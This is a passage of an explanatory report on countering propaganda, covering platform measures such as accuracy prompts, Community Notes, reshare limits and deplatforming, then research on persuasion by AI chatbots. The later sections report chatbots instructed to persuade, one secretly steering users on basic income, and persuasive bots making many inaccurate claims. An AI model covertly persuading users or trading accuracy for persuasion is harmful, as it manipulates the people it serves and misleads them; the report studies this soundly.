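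A compulsory course also needs a government willing to introduce it. Schoenberger reports the concern that politicians who spread misinformation or benefit from it will have little reason to do so.

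## Changes made by social media platforms

Media courses struggle to reach adults, but a social media company can reach all its users at once by changing its product. In late 2020, 231 million American adults used Facebook each month, according to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023).

Some of these changes, such as accuracy prompts, depend heavily on users. Others, such as removing a propagandist's account, ask nothing of them.

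### Accuracy prompts

People often say they would share headlines that they could recognise as false if asked to judge their accuracy. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, attribute part of this to inattention. In the accuracy prompt they tested most, people rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline before deciding what to share. In other versions, people watch a 30-second video or are told that most people think it very important to share only accurate news.

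Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 experiments that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Their analysis included unpublished experiments, which guards against selective publication. Without a prompt, people's average willingness to share, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 34.1 for false headlines and 39.6 for true ones. After a prompt, it was 30.9 for false headlines and 40.4 for true ones. Willingness to share false headlines fell by about 10%, while the small increase for true headlines could have been due to chance. Unlike course B in the first section, the prompts did not make people warier of everything.

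The researchers also describe the result as a 72% increase in sharing discernment, the gap between the two averages. The percentage is large because the gap was so small to begin with, and the increase was about four points out of 100.

These are stated intentions, recorded soon after the prompt. Pennycook and Rand also cite a large field experiment on Twitter in which prompts improved the quality of the news users later shared. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022), they call for more research on how long the effect lasts and whether people get used to the prompts.

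A company can use prompts without deciding what is true, which makes them easier to defend than most other measures. But prompts have no effect on a campaign's own accounts, because the operators already know what they are posting.

### Warning labels

Platforms can attach fact-checkers' verdicts to posts as warning labels, so that users don't have to work out for themselves which posts are false. Earlier studies cited in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that labels reduce people's belief in false posts and their stated willingness to share them. But professional fact-checking is expensive and hard to do quickly or on a large scale.

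Users also have to trust the checkers. *Social Media Use and Health*, a research review, warns that corrections may work less well in polarised or low-trust settings, because people judge a correction by its source and by what they already believe. Labels may therefore be least effective with the people who most distrust established institutions, and propagandists often target these people.

People may also take the absence of a label as a sign that a post is accurate. If fact-checkers review only a tenth of false posts, the rest could become slightly more believable.

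### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, has its users check posts through a system called Community Notes. Volunteers propose notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X uses a "bridging" algorithm that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree, because in a simple vote the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked.

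In its basic form, the algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The algorithm finds the positions for raters and notes that best reproduce the whole pattern of ratings, without any labels for who is liberal or conservative. People who tend to like the same notes therefore end up close together. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the last term is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval. The note's helpfulness score is the approval that this shared outlook doesn't explain, and X displays the note only if that score passes a threshold.

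Suppose 900 raters lean one way and 100 lean the other. Note A has the approval of 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one, while note B has the approval of 70% of each. Note A would win a simple vote by 82% to 70%. If the two groups are equally far from the centre, the algorithm in effect averages their approval rates, so B ranks higher, with 70% to A's 50%.

This makes it hard for one side to take over the system. But because the algorithm measures agreement rather than truth, an accurate note may never appear if one side refuses to accept it, which is most likely with partisan propaganda.

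Slaughter and colleagues measured the effect of published notes. Between March and June 2023, they tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note. X published notes on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted mix of posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared but never received a published note themselves. The table shows how the effect on reposts varied with how quickly the note appeared. Each of the first four rows covers a quarter of the noted posts.

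| Time before the note appeared | Change in reposts after the note | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |
| All noted posts | −46.1% | −11.6% |

Once a note appeared on a post, reposts fell by almost half. But half of the notes took more than 23 hours to appear, and by then most of the sharing was over. Over a post's whole life, the drop in reposts was therefore smaller, and the drop in views was smaller still, at 5.5%. Only about one in six of the tracked posts received a published note, so if all of them had been equally popular, notes would have prevented about 1% of their total views. Some of the posts without notes were presumably accurate and didn't need one.

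Notes also shortened long chains of reposts more than they reduced direct reposts of the original. This suggests notes influence strangers more than an account's own followers, who may be more loyal to it.

Other studies seem to contradict these results. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared engagement with misleading posts before and after X expanded the system. It found no reduction and suggested that a likely reason was the delay before notes appeared. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one research team first found a 61% reduction in the spread of noted posts and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Much of the disagreement may arise because the researchers compared different things. Notes can halve the later sharing of the posts they appear on and still have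 little effect on misinformation overall if most misleading posts get a note late or not at all.

X has since sped up the system and now automatically attaches notes to other posts that reuse an image or link from a noted post. The 2023 figures may therefore understate the current effect of notes.

### Limits on sharing

A platform can also slow the spread of messages without judging their content. Since April 2020, WhatsApp has limited users to one chat at a time when they forward a message that has already been forwarded many times. WhatsApp said that the forwarding of such messages then fell by 70%. Because the service is encrypted, outsiders can't check how many of those messages were false rumours rather than jokes or useful advice.

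The best experimental evidence comes from a stricter limit tested on Facebook in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). The researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for three months around the 2020 American election. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories, but they also knew less about current events.

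Andrew Guess explained in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) that removing all reshared content leaves people less informed because more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

### The 2020 election experiments

The reshare experiment was part of a large collaboration between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outside academics. Other teams in the project changed how Facebook ranked posts or paid people to stay off the platforms.

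| Change | Participants | Effect on what they saw | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reshared posts, three months | About 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news | None detected |
| Newest posts first, three months | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | On Facebook, over two-thirds more from untrustworthy sources, but almost half as much uncivil content | None detected |
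| Fewer posts from like-minded sources, three months | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded share down from 53.7% to 36.2% | None detected |
| Account switched off, six weeks | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram, including controls | Nothing on that platform | No significant change in polarisation |

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the second change, putting the newest posts first, which is a popular proposal for weakening the algorithm's influence. People saw more untrustworthy content and spent much less time on the two platforms. Some of that time went to other apps. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that participants' use of TikTok rose by 36% and their use of YouTube by 20%.

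Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. They measured the effect on eight outcomes, including belief in false claims, views of the candidates and dislike of the other party. None changed measurably, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. Participants were more likely than before to click on or respond to the like-minded posts they still saw.

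Participants who gave up Facebook knew less about recent news. They became slightly better at telling true statements from misinformation, but that gain could have been due to chance.

Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to observe the project, wrote that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", but he judged the studies rigorous. Meta had no power to block the findings.

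### Why attitudes hardly moved

Feeds may matter less than many people assume. Persuasion is difficult, especially in a fierce presidential campaign, and people also hear about politics from friends and television. But there are several other possible explanations for the experiments' results.

One possible reason the experiments had little effect on opinions is that they made only a small change to the political content people saw. Politics made up only about 7% of the median Facebook user's feed. In the experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources, the control group saw about two posts a day from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation, and the treatment group saw about 1.4. Seeing 0.6 fewer of these posts a day was unlikely to change many opinions.

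Another limitation is that the experiment lasted only three months. Father Coughlin was on the radio for years, and the participants had been using Facebook long before the experiment began. A feed could shape opinions over ten years, and changing it for three months might not undo that influence. The experiment with switched-off accounts has the same limitation, since it shows only that any effect of Facebook on polarisation is small or takes longer than a few weeks to build up.

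The experiments also changed feeds only for individual participants. Their friends kept posting what the usual algorithm had shown them, and politicians and publishers kept writing for that algorithm. All of them might have behaved differently if Meta had changed the feed for the whole country. The European ban on RT and Sputnik provides some support for this idea, because it reduced even pro-Russian tweets that never named the two outlets, but this evidence covers only posts, not attitudes.

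The comparison group was also unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ordinary feed around the election to limit claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%.

The emergency measures matter for the experiment that showed users the newest posts first, in which the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed. If the measures were in force throughout the experiment and cut the ordinary feed's share by 24%, the difference without them would have been only about 22%. Because they overlapped with only part of the experiment, the true figure is probably between 22% and 40.9%.

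The small change in political content is the best-supported of these explanations, because the researchers measured it. The idea that a whole network must change is plausible, but an experiment on individuals can't test it. The results are good evidence that temporarily changing one person's feed does little, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a permanent change for everyone.

### Ranking by content

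The like-minded experiment moved posts down the feed based on who had posted them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile content instead. They recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four.

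After three days with the feed unchanged, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. A week later, on a scale from 0 to 100, people who had seen fewer flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. The researchers say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

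The result suggests that the content of posts matters more than whether the people posting them are like-minded. But it doesn't clearly contradict the Facebook experiments. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, a two-degree change is about 0.1 standard deviations, close to the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. The estimates are also imprecise, since the true gain in warmth could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The main survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

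The participants' activity on X did not change significantly, so a company might be able to adopt such a ranking without losing much business. However, it would have to rely on a model to classify political posts as hostile, and harsh but deserved criticism of a government might score as high for hostility as propaganda.

### Removing accounts

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed President Trump's account and about 70,000 others. The removals didn't require users to judge anything or change their behaviour. As with Coughlin, they came only after the election.

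McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) followed a panel of more than 500,000 active users in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*. Twitter's account bans after January 6th, 2021 reduced the circulation of misinformation across the platform, and people who had followed the banned accounts also shared less of it. The number of people in the panel sharing material from QAnon, a conspiracy movement, fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

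It is hard to say how much of the decline the removals caused. The attack shocked many people, and claims about the election were losing their purpose as a new president took office. Some users left Twitter in protest and may have kept sharing the same claims elsewhere.

*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) compared Twitter users with similar accounts on Reddit to try to account for outside events. It measured users' politics by the news sites they linked to. Immediately after the removals, the Twitter users' links became more extreme, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and the more left-wing *HuffPost*. Over the following year they moved back towards the centre, while Reddit showed no such long-term trend. Conservatives were less likely than others to remain active on Twitter,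 so their departure may explain some of the apparent moderation.

Substitution is a problem here too. Buntain and Snegovaya cite studies in which banned users moved to less regulated sites and became more toxic or more extreme. Video makers banned from YouTube kept their work on a rival site, BitChute, and ordinary Twitter users continued to link to it. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that content from a cluster of right-wing accounts, including Trump's, fell sharply after the removals but later partly recovered.

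### A model of combined measures

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, estimated what several modest measures could do together. They fitted a model, borrowed from research on infectious disease, to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 election. It advances in steps of five minutes:

expected posts = exp(α + β × previous virality)

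virality = previous virality × fading + log(followers just reached)

In the model, virality is how much attention a story is getting. The parameter α sets the background rate of posting, and β sets how strongly attention leads to new posts. Each new post reaches the poster's followers and adds to virality, while interest fades over time. The researchers fitted these values separately to 454 bursts of sharing, then reran the model with changes that imitated each measure.

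| Measure | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove all posts on every false story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove all posts on every false story after four hours | 55.6% |
| Cut the virality of every false story by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Prompts that cut sharing by 5% | 15.2% |
| Prompts that cut sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Prompts that cut sharing by 20% | 40.3% |
| Ban verified accounts that spread three false stories | 12.7% |
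| Modest package | 53.3% |
| Stronger package | 63.0% |

A 10% cut in sharing reduces total posts by 26% because the effect compounds. Fewer people see the story in the first five minutes, so fewer share it in the next five. The impressive results in the first three rows depend on the platform finding every false story within hours.

The modest package makes more realistic assumptions. The platform slows only 5% of stories, after two hours, and removes a fifth of those after four hours. Prompts cut sharing by 10%. Accounts that Twitter had already banned stay banned, and the three-story rule covers verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. Slowing or removing 5% of stories can prevent only about 5% of posts on average, so most of the package's benefit must come from the prompts and bans. The stronger package roughly doubles several of these measures but prevents only about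 ten percentage points more.

The package's assumption about the effect of prompts is also its weakest. The 10% figure matches what Pennycook and Rand found, but they measured what people said they would share just after a single prompt. If users got used to the prompts and the effect halved, prompts alone would prevent 15% of posts instead of 26%.

Views may also fall by less than posts. With Community Notes, views fell by only about half as much as reposts. If the same were true here, the modest package would cut views by roughly 27%. Cutting the campaign's audience by that much in the first section's worked example would prevent about 8,000 of the 30,000 conversions, slightly fewer than the 9,000 that the block prevents. This estimate is on the high side, because the package targets false stories that spread quickly, and much propaganda is neither false nor viral.

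Nobody has tested the package on a real platform. The model covers only Twitter, so it can't show whether users would take the stories to another site. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that testing the package would require a platform to apply it to millions of people.

### How easily companies reverse the measures

A company can change its platform overnight and reverse the change just as quickly. Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook stayed low only until March 2021. Some employees say that Meta ended the emergency measures because they hindered growth.

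Twitter reversed many of its bans after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. It restored Trump's account that November. The company also ended free access to its data, so outside researchers would now struggle to repeat the studies of 2021.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, and Meta replaced them with a system modelled on Community Notes. TikTok added a similar system, Footnotes, the same year but kept its professional fact-checkers. Such systems can draw on far more people than a fact-checking team can, and may be more acceptable to users who distrust experts. But they must wait for raters with opposing views to agree, whereas a few professionals could act on a false post under Meta's earlier programme.

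*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* notes that measures aimed at individuals depend less on technology companies' willingness to act. People who have learned to check a source keep that skill when a platform changes owner, though they may forget it over time.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has tried to make platforms' efforts less voluntary through its Digital Services Act. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess each year how their services could contribute to serious harms, including harm to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. A company may choose its own measures, such as labels, notes or changes to its ranking, if it can show that they are effective.

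The European Commission enforces these duties on the largest platforms. When it suspects a breach, it investigates and publishes preliminary findings. The company can then see the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. In that decision, the Commission may fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

This process is slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of such advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU, and the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. The same day, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) covered demands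 for better reporting tools on Facebook and Instagram.

In December 2025 the Commission also fined X €120 million over its misleading "verified" badges, its advertising records and its refusal to give researchers data. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to correct its violations (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok was in breach, and it told the company to change its main video feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

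Little of this enforcement directly concerns propaganda. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, mainly covers children's safety and addictive design. Fraud and harm to children are easier for a regulator to act on than political speech, because few people defend them.

Some of the remedies the Commission wants from Meta could still make propaganda harder to spread. Verifying who is behind advertisements and detecting fake accounts that post them in bulk would hinder operations such as Doppelgänger, which relied on unverified advertisers and fake accounts.

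## Whether people can recognise and resist persuasion by AI

A platform can label a post or slow its spread because many people see the same post. A chatbot writes new text for each user, and usually nobody else reads it, so resisting persuasion depends more on the user.

### How far a conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. In them, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, people moved 9.4 points towards the model's side, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, between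 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers then looked for what made models more persuasive. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, made more difference. In one method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the user's mind. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o.

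Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values were less effective. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The chatbots' claims became less accurate as the chatbots became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the figure for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information to persuade. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Chatbots in those conditions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

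In a 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. They randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot arguing for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points, and roughly one respondent in ten switched their stated vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics (Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*), and few voters can have had firm opinions on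 that subject.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

People have always faced skilled human persuaders, so it matters whether AI is more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 written conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a £1,000 prize.

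| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, so it seems to have won by supplying more information.

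Among people who opposed a statement at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The 48% figure resembles a persuasion rate, and is higher than the 28% that Wang estimated for Father Coughlin's broadcasts. But it includes people who would have changed their answer anyway, and the researchers asked for opinions straight after the conversation, whereas Wang's estimate is based on votes.

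### What happens when nobody has to listen

All of these participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, usually for money. Outside an experiment, people can ignore the subject or close the window. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

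The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21 in 100.

The hidden version failed partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Brief mentions also had little effect on people who saw them. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many opportunities to raise it were no more persuaded than the rest.

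On these figures, an openly persuasive chatbot would need only about one voter in twenty to choose to talk to it to change as many votes as the hidden one. Even that share may be hard to reach. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics also tend to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade.

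The experiment doesn't rule out that a company that tried harder to persuade users could have a larger effect. The researchers kept their instructions restrained and did not post-train the model to persuade. But they also made choices that may have increased the effect. They picked an issue on which few Americans have fixed opinions and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that argued harder might lose customers.

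### Why looking for propaganda devices helps little

Clyde Miller's seven devices were a guide to recognising slogans, symbols and insults, but a persuasive chatbot uses few of these. Lin and colleagues told their chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the voter's own views (Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025)). A user who discounts the politeness is still left with most of the argument.

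Of the propaganda devices the Lees described, only card stacking, the selective use of facts, fits persuasion by chatbots well. The Lees advised asking about the alternatives and the evidence for each, but a chatbot will answer those questions immediately, fluently and in favour of the position it is arguing for.

Checking the claims against other sources would be better, but the user would soon fall behind. If a nine-minute conversation contained 22 claims, a new one would appear about every 25 seconds. Checking them all by lateral reading, at two minutes each, would take 44 minutes. Six or seven would be inaccurate, so a user who rejected every claim would also reject about 15 accurate ones.

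Catching the inaccurate claims might not reduce the persuasion much either, and someone who caught them all would still have heard only the facts that suited one side. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across their experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion, but the number of inaccurate claims made no detectable further difference.

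Fact-checking has even less to offer against an appeal to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. Getting people to plan how they would act, or to agree to small steps first, produced more signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, and who may therefore have had no false belief for a lesson to correct.

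These petitions took little effort to sign, and the participants were again paid. But the result fits the Institute for Propaganda Analysis's second list, the ABCs, better than its seven devices. The question "what is this trying to get me to do, and why am I inclined to do it?" applies to a request for a signature as well as to an argument.

### Telling AI work from human work

A user might be more careful on learning that a machine had written the argument. People are poor at working this out for themselves.

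The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which people mistook text from GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another, listeners mistook AI copies of a voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. People often did no better than chance at identifying deepfakes, though material that combined video, sound and text was easier to identify than text or sound alone. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which concerns fake legal evidence, cites a study across several countries that had similar results for pictures, sound and text. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) describes recent results as only slightly better than random guessing.

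Expertise helps people recognise AI text less than one might expect. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review, describes a test in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German theses. They correctly identified 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. That is better than guessing but of little use where AI text is uncommon. If one text in ten came from AI, then out of every 1,000 texts these lecturers would flag 57 AI texts and 324 human ones, so about 85% of the texts they flagged would be human. Surgeons reading job applications and therapists reading psychological advice could not tell AI text from human text.

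Training can help people detect particular kinds of material. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports that a short course helped people with an exceptional memory for faces to spot artificial ones. They improved on most of the images, including those without obvious flaws. The paper also cites a different course, for people of ordinary ability, with an effect that lasted at least 20 days. That is a short time, and AI companies can remove the flaws a course teaches people to look for. *What you see is not what you get anymore* found that older people were less accurate at judging AI images, and that even experienced users were too confident in their judgement. A course that raised confidence more than skill could worsen this overconfidence.

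Leo Pekkala therefore seems right to advise Finnish pupils to check another source instead of looking for flaws in the picture. The advice works equally well for a genuine photograph with a false caption.

### Labels

Labels can identify AI material so that people do not have to spot it themselves. The evidence suggests that labels inform people but do not make them harder to persuade. The next section covers the rules that require labels.

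In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

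Earlier results conflict. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought AI had written them. Part of the conflict may come from asking people to rate an argument instead of measuring whether it changed their opinion, since someone can rate an AI's argument poorly and still end up agreeing with it.

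In a conversation, a label also gives most people information they already have. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot under one of three conditions.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
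| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, but the useful information was its purpose. People who saw the chatbot's instructions, which included one to hide that purpose, argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind it.

The researchers had picked issues on which people were relatively easy to persuade. Their notice combined several pieces of information, so it is unclear which one worked. It also depends on an honest operator, because a company or government that hides its chatbot's purpose will not volunteer the instructions. Regulators would therefore need to be able to check them.

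### A warning before the conversation

A school or a public campaign can give a general warning without the operator's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read a few sentences explaining that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take.

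The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Knowing which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. Trust in AI in general fell by less than a point, a drop that could have been due to chance.

This effect is larger than the one-quarter reduction assumed for training in the first section's worked example. If a warning reached everyone and kept its full effect, it would prevent 48% of conversions, compared with 30% for the block. If it reached a fifth of the audience, as the training does in that example, it would prevent less than 10%.

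The full effect is unlikely to last, though, because participants read the warning just before the conversation and gave their opinions right after it. People who saw the same notice every day might stop reading it, and those who heard it once at school might not remember it when a chatbot brings up a tax proposal while giving them a recipe. Awareness is also not always enough, since many voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments changed their minds even though they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

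The warning is only part of an inoculation, which also needs a weakened attack and a refutation. Nobody seems to have tested the full method against chatbots yet, and such trials would be harder to design because nobody knows in advance which of thousands of claims a chatbot will make. A lesson could instead let pupils argue with a deliberately one-sided chatbot and then read the case it left out. Researchers would have to test those pupils weeks later, with a different chatbot and no reminder.

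It is also unclear whether the warning improves people's judgement or makes them resist everything a chatbot tells them. Orchinik and Rand used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results cannot show whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot arguing against misconceptions about economics was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A warning that makes people suspicious of a manipulative chatbot could therefore also make them ignore an accurate one.

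### Using the same method to correct false beliefs

Chatbots can be good at correcting false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Later trials support this finding. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

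Waldron describes another experiment in which the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The arguments, rather than any special respect for machines, seem to have persuaded them. Unlike a leaflet or a television advertisement, a chatbot can answer the particular evidence that a believer finds convincing.

Ethan Porter, a misinformation researcher at George Washington University, told Scientific American that the 2025 studies show people do not reject facts merely because they conflict with what they already believe. The philosopher Adina Roskies said that "people are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy". A chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory could use the same method to talk someone else into one, so the outcome depends on who instructs the chatbot and how accurate it is. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the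 chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts.

Chatbots that correct false beliefs also have the same problem of reach as chatbots that spread propaganda. The people in the trials agreed to discuss their beliefs, while most believers in a conspiracy theory are not looking for someone to refute it. People who ask a chatbot whether a rumour is true have chosen to hear the answer, but they may be the least in need of correction. Each conversation also dealt with one belief, which is closer to correcting a single error than to teaching people how to judge claims. Someone who relies on a chatbot to judge every rumour gets little practice in judging rumours independently.

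### AI literacy in schools

Schools have begun to teach AI literacy, which usually means how AI systems work, how to use them and how to assess their output. Finland's lessons are among the best known. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, are developing a common framework for primary and secondary schools (IEA, 2025). None of the trials above tested whether an ordinary school course helps people resist a persuasive chatbot.

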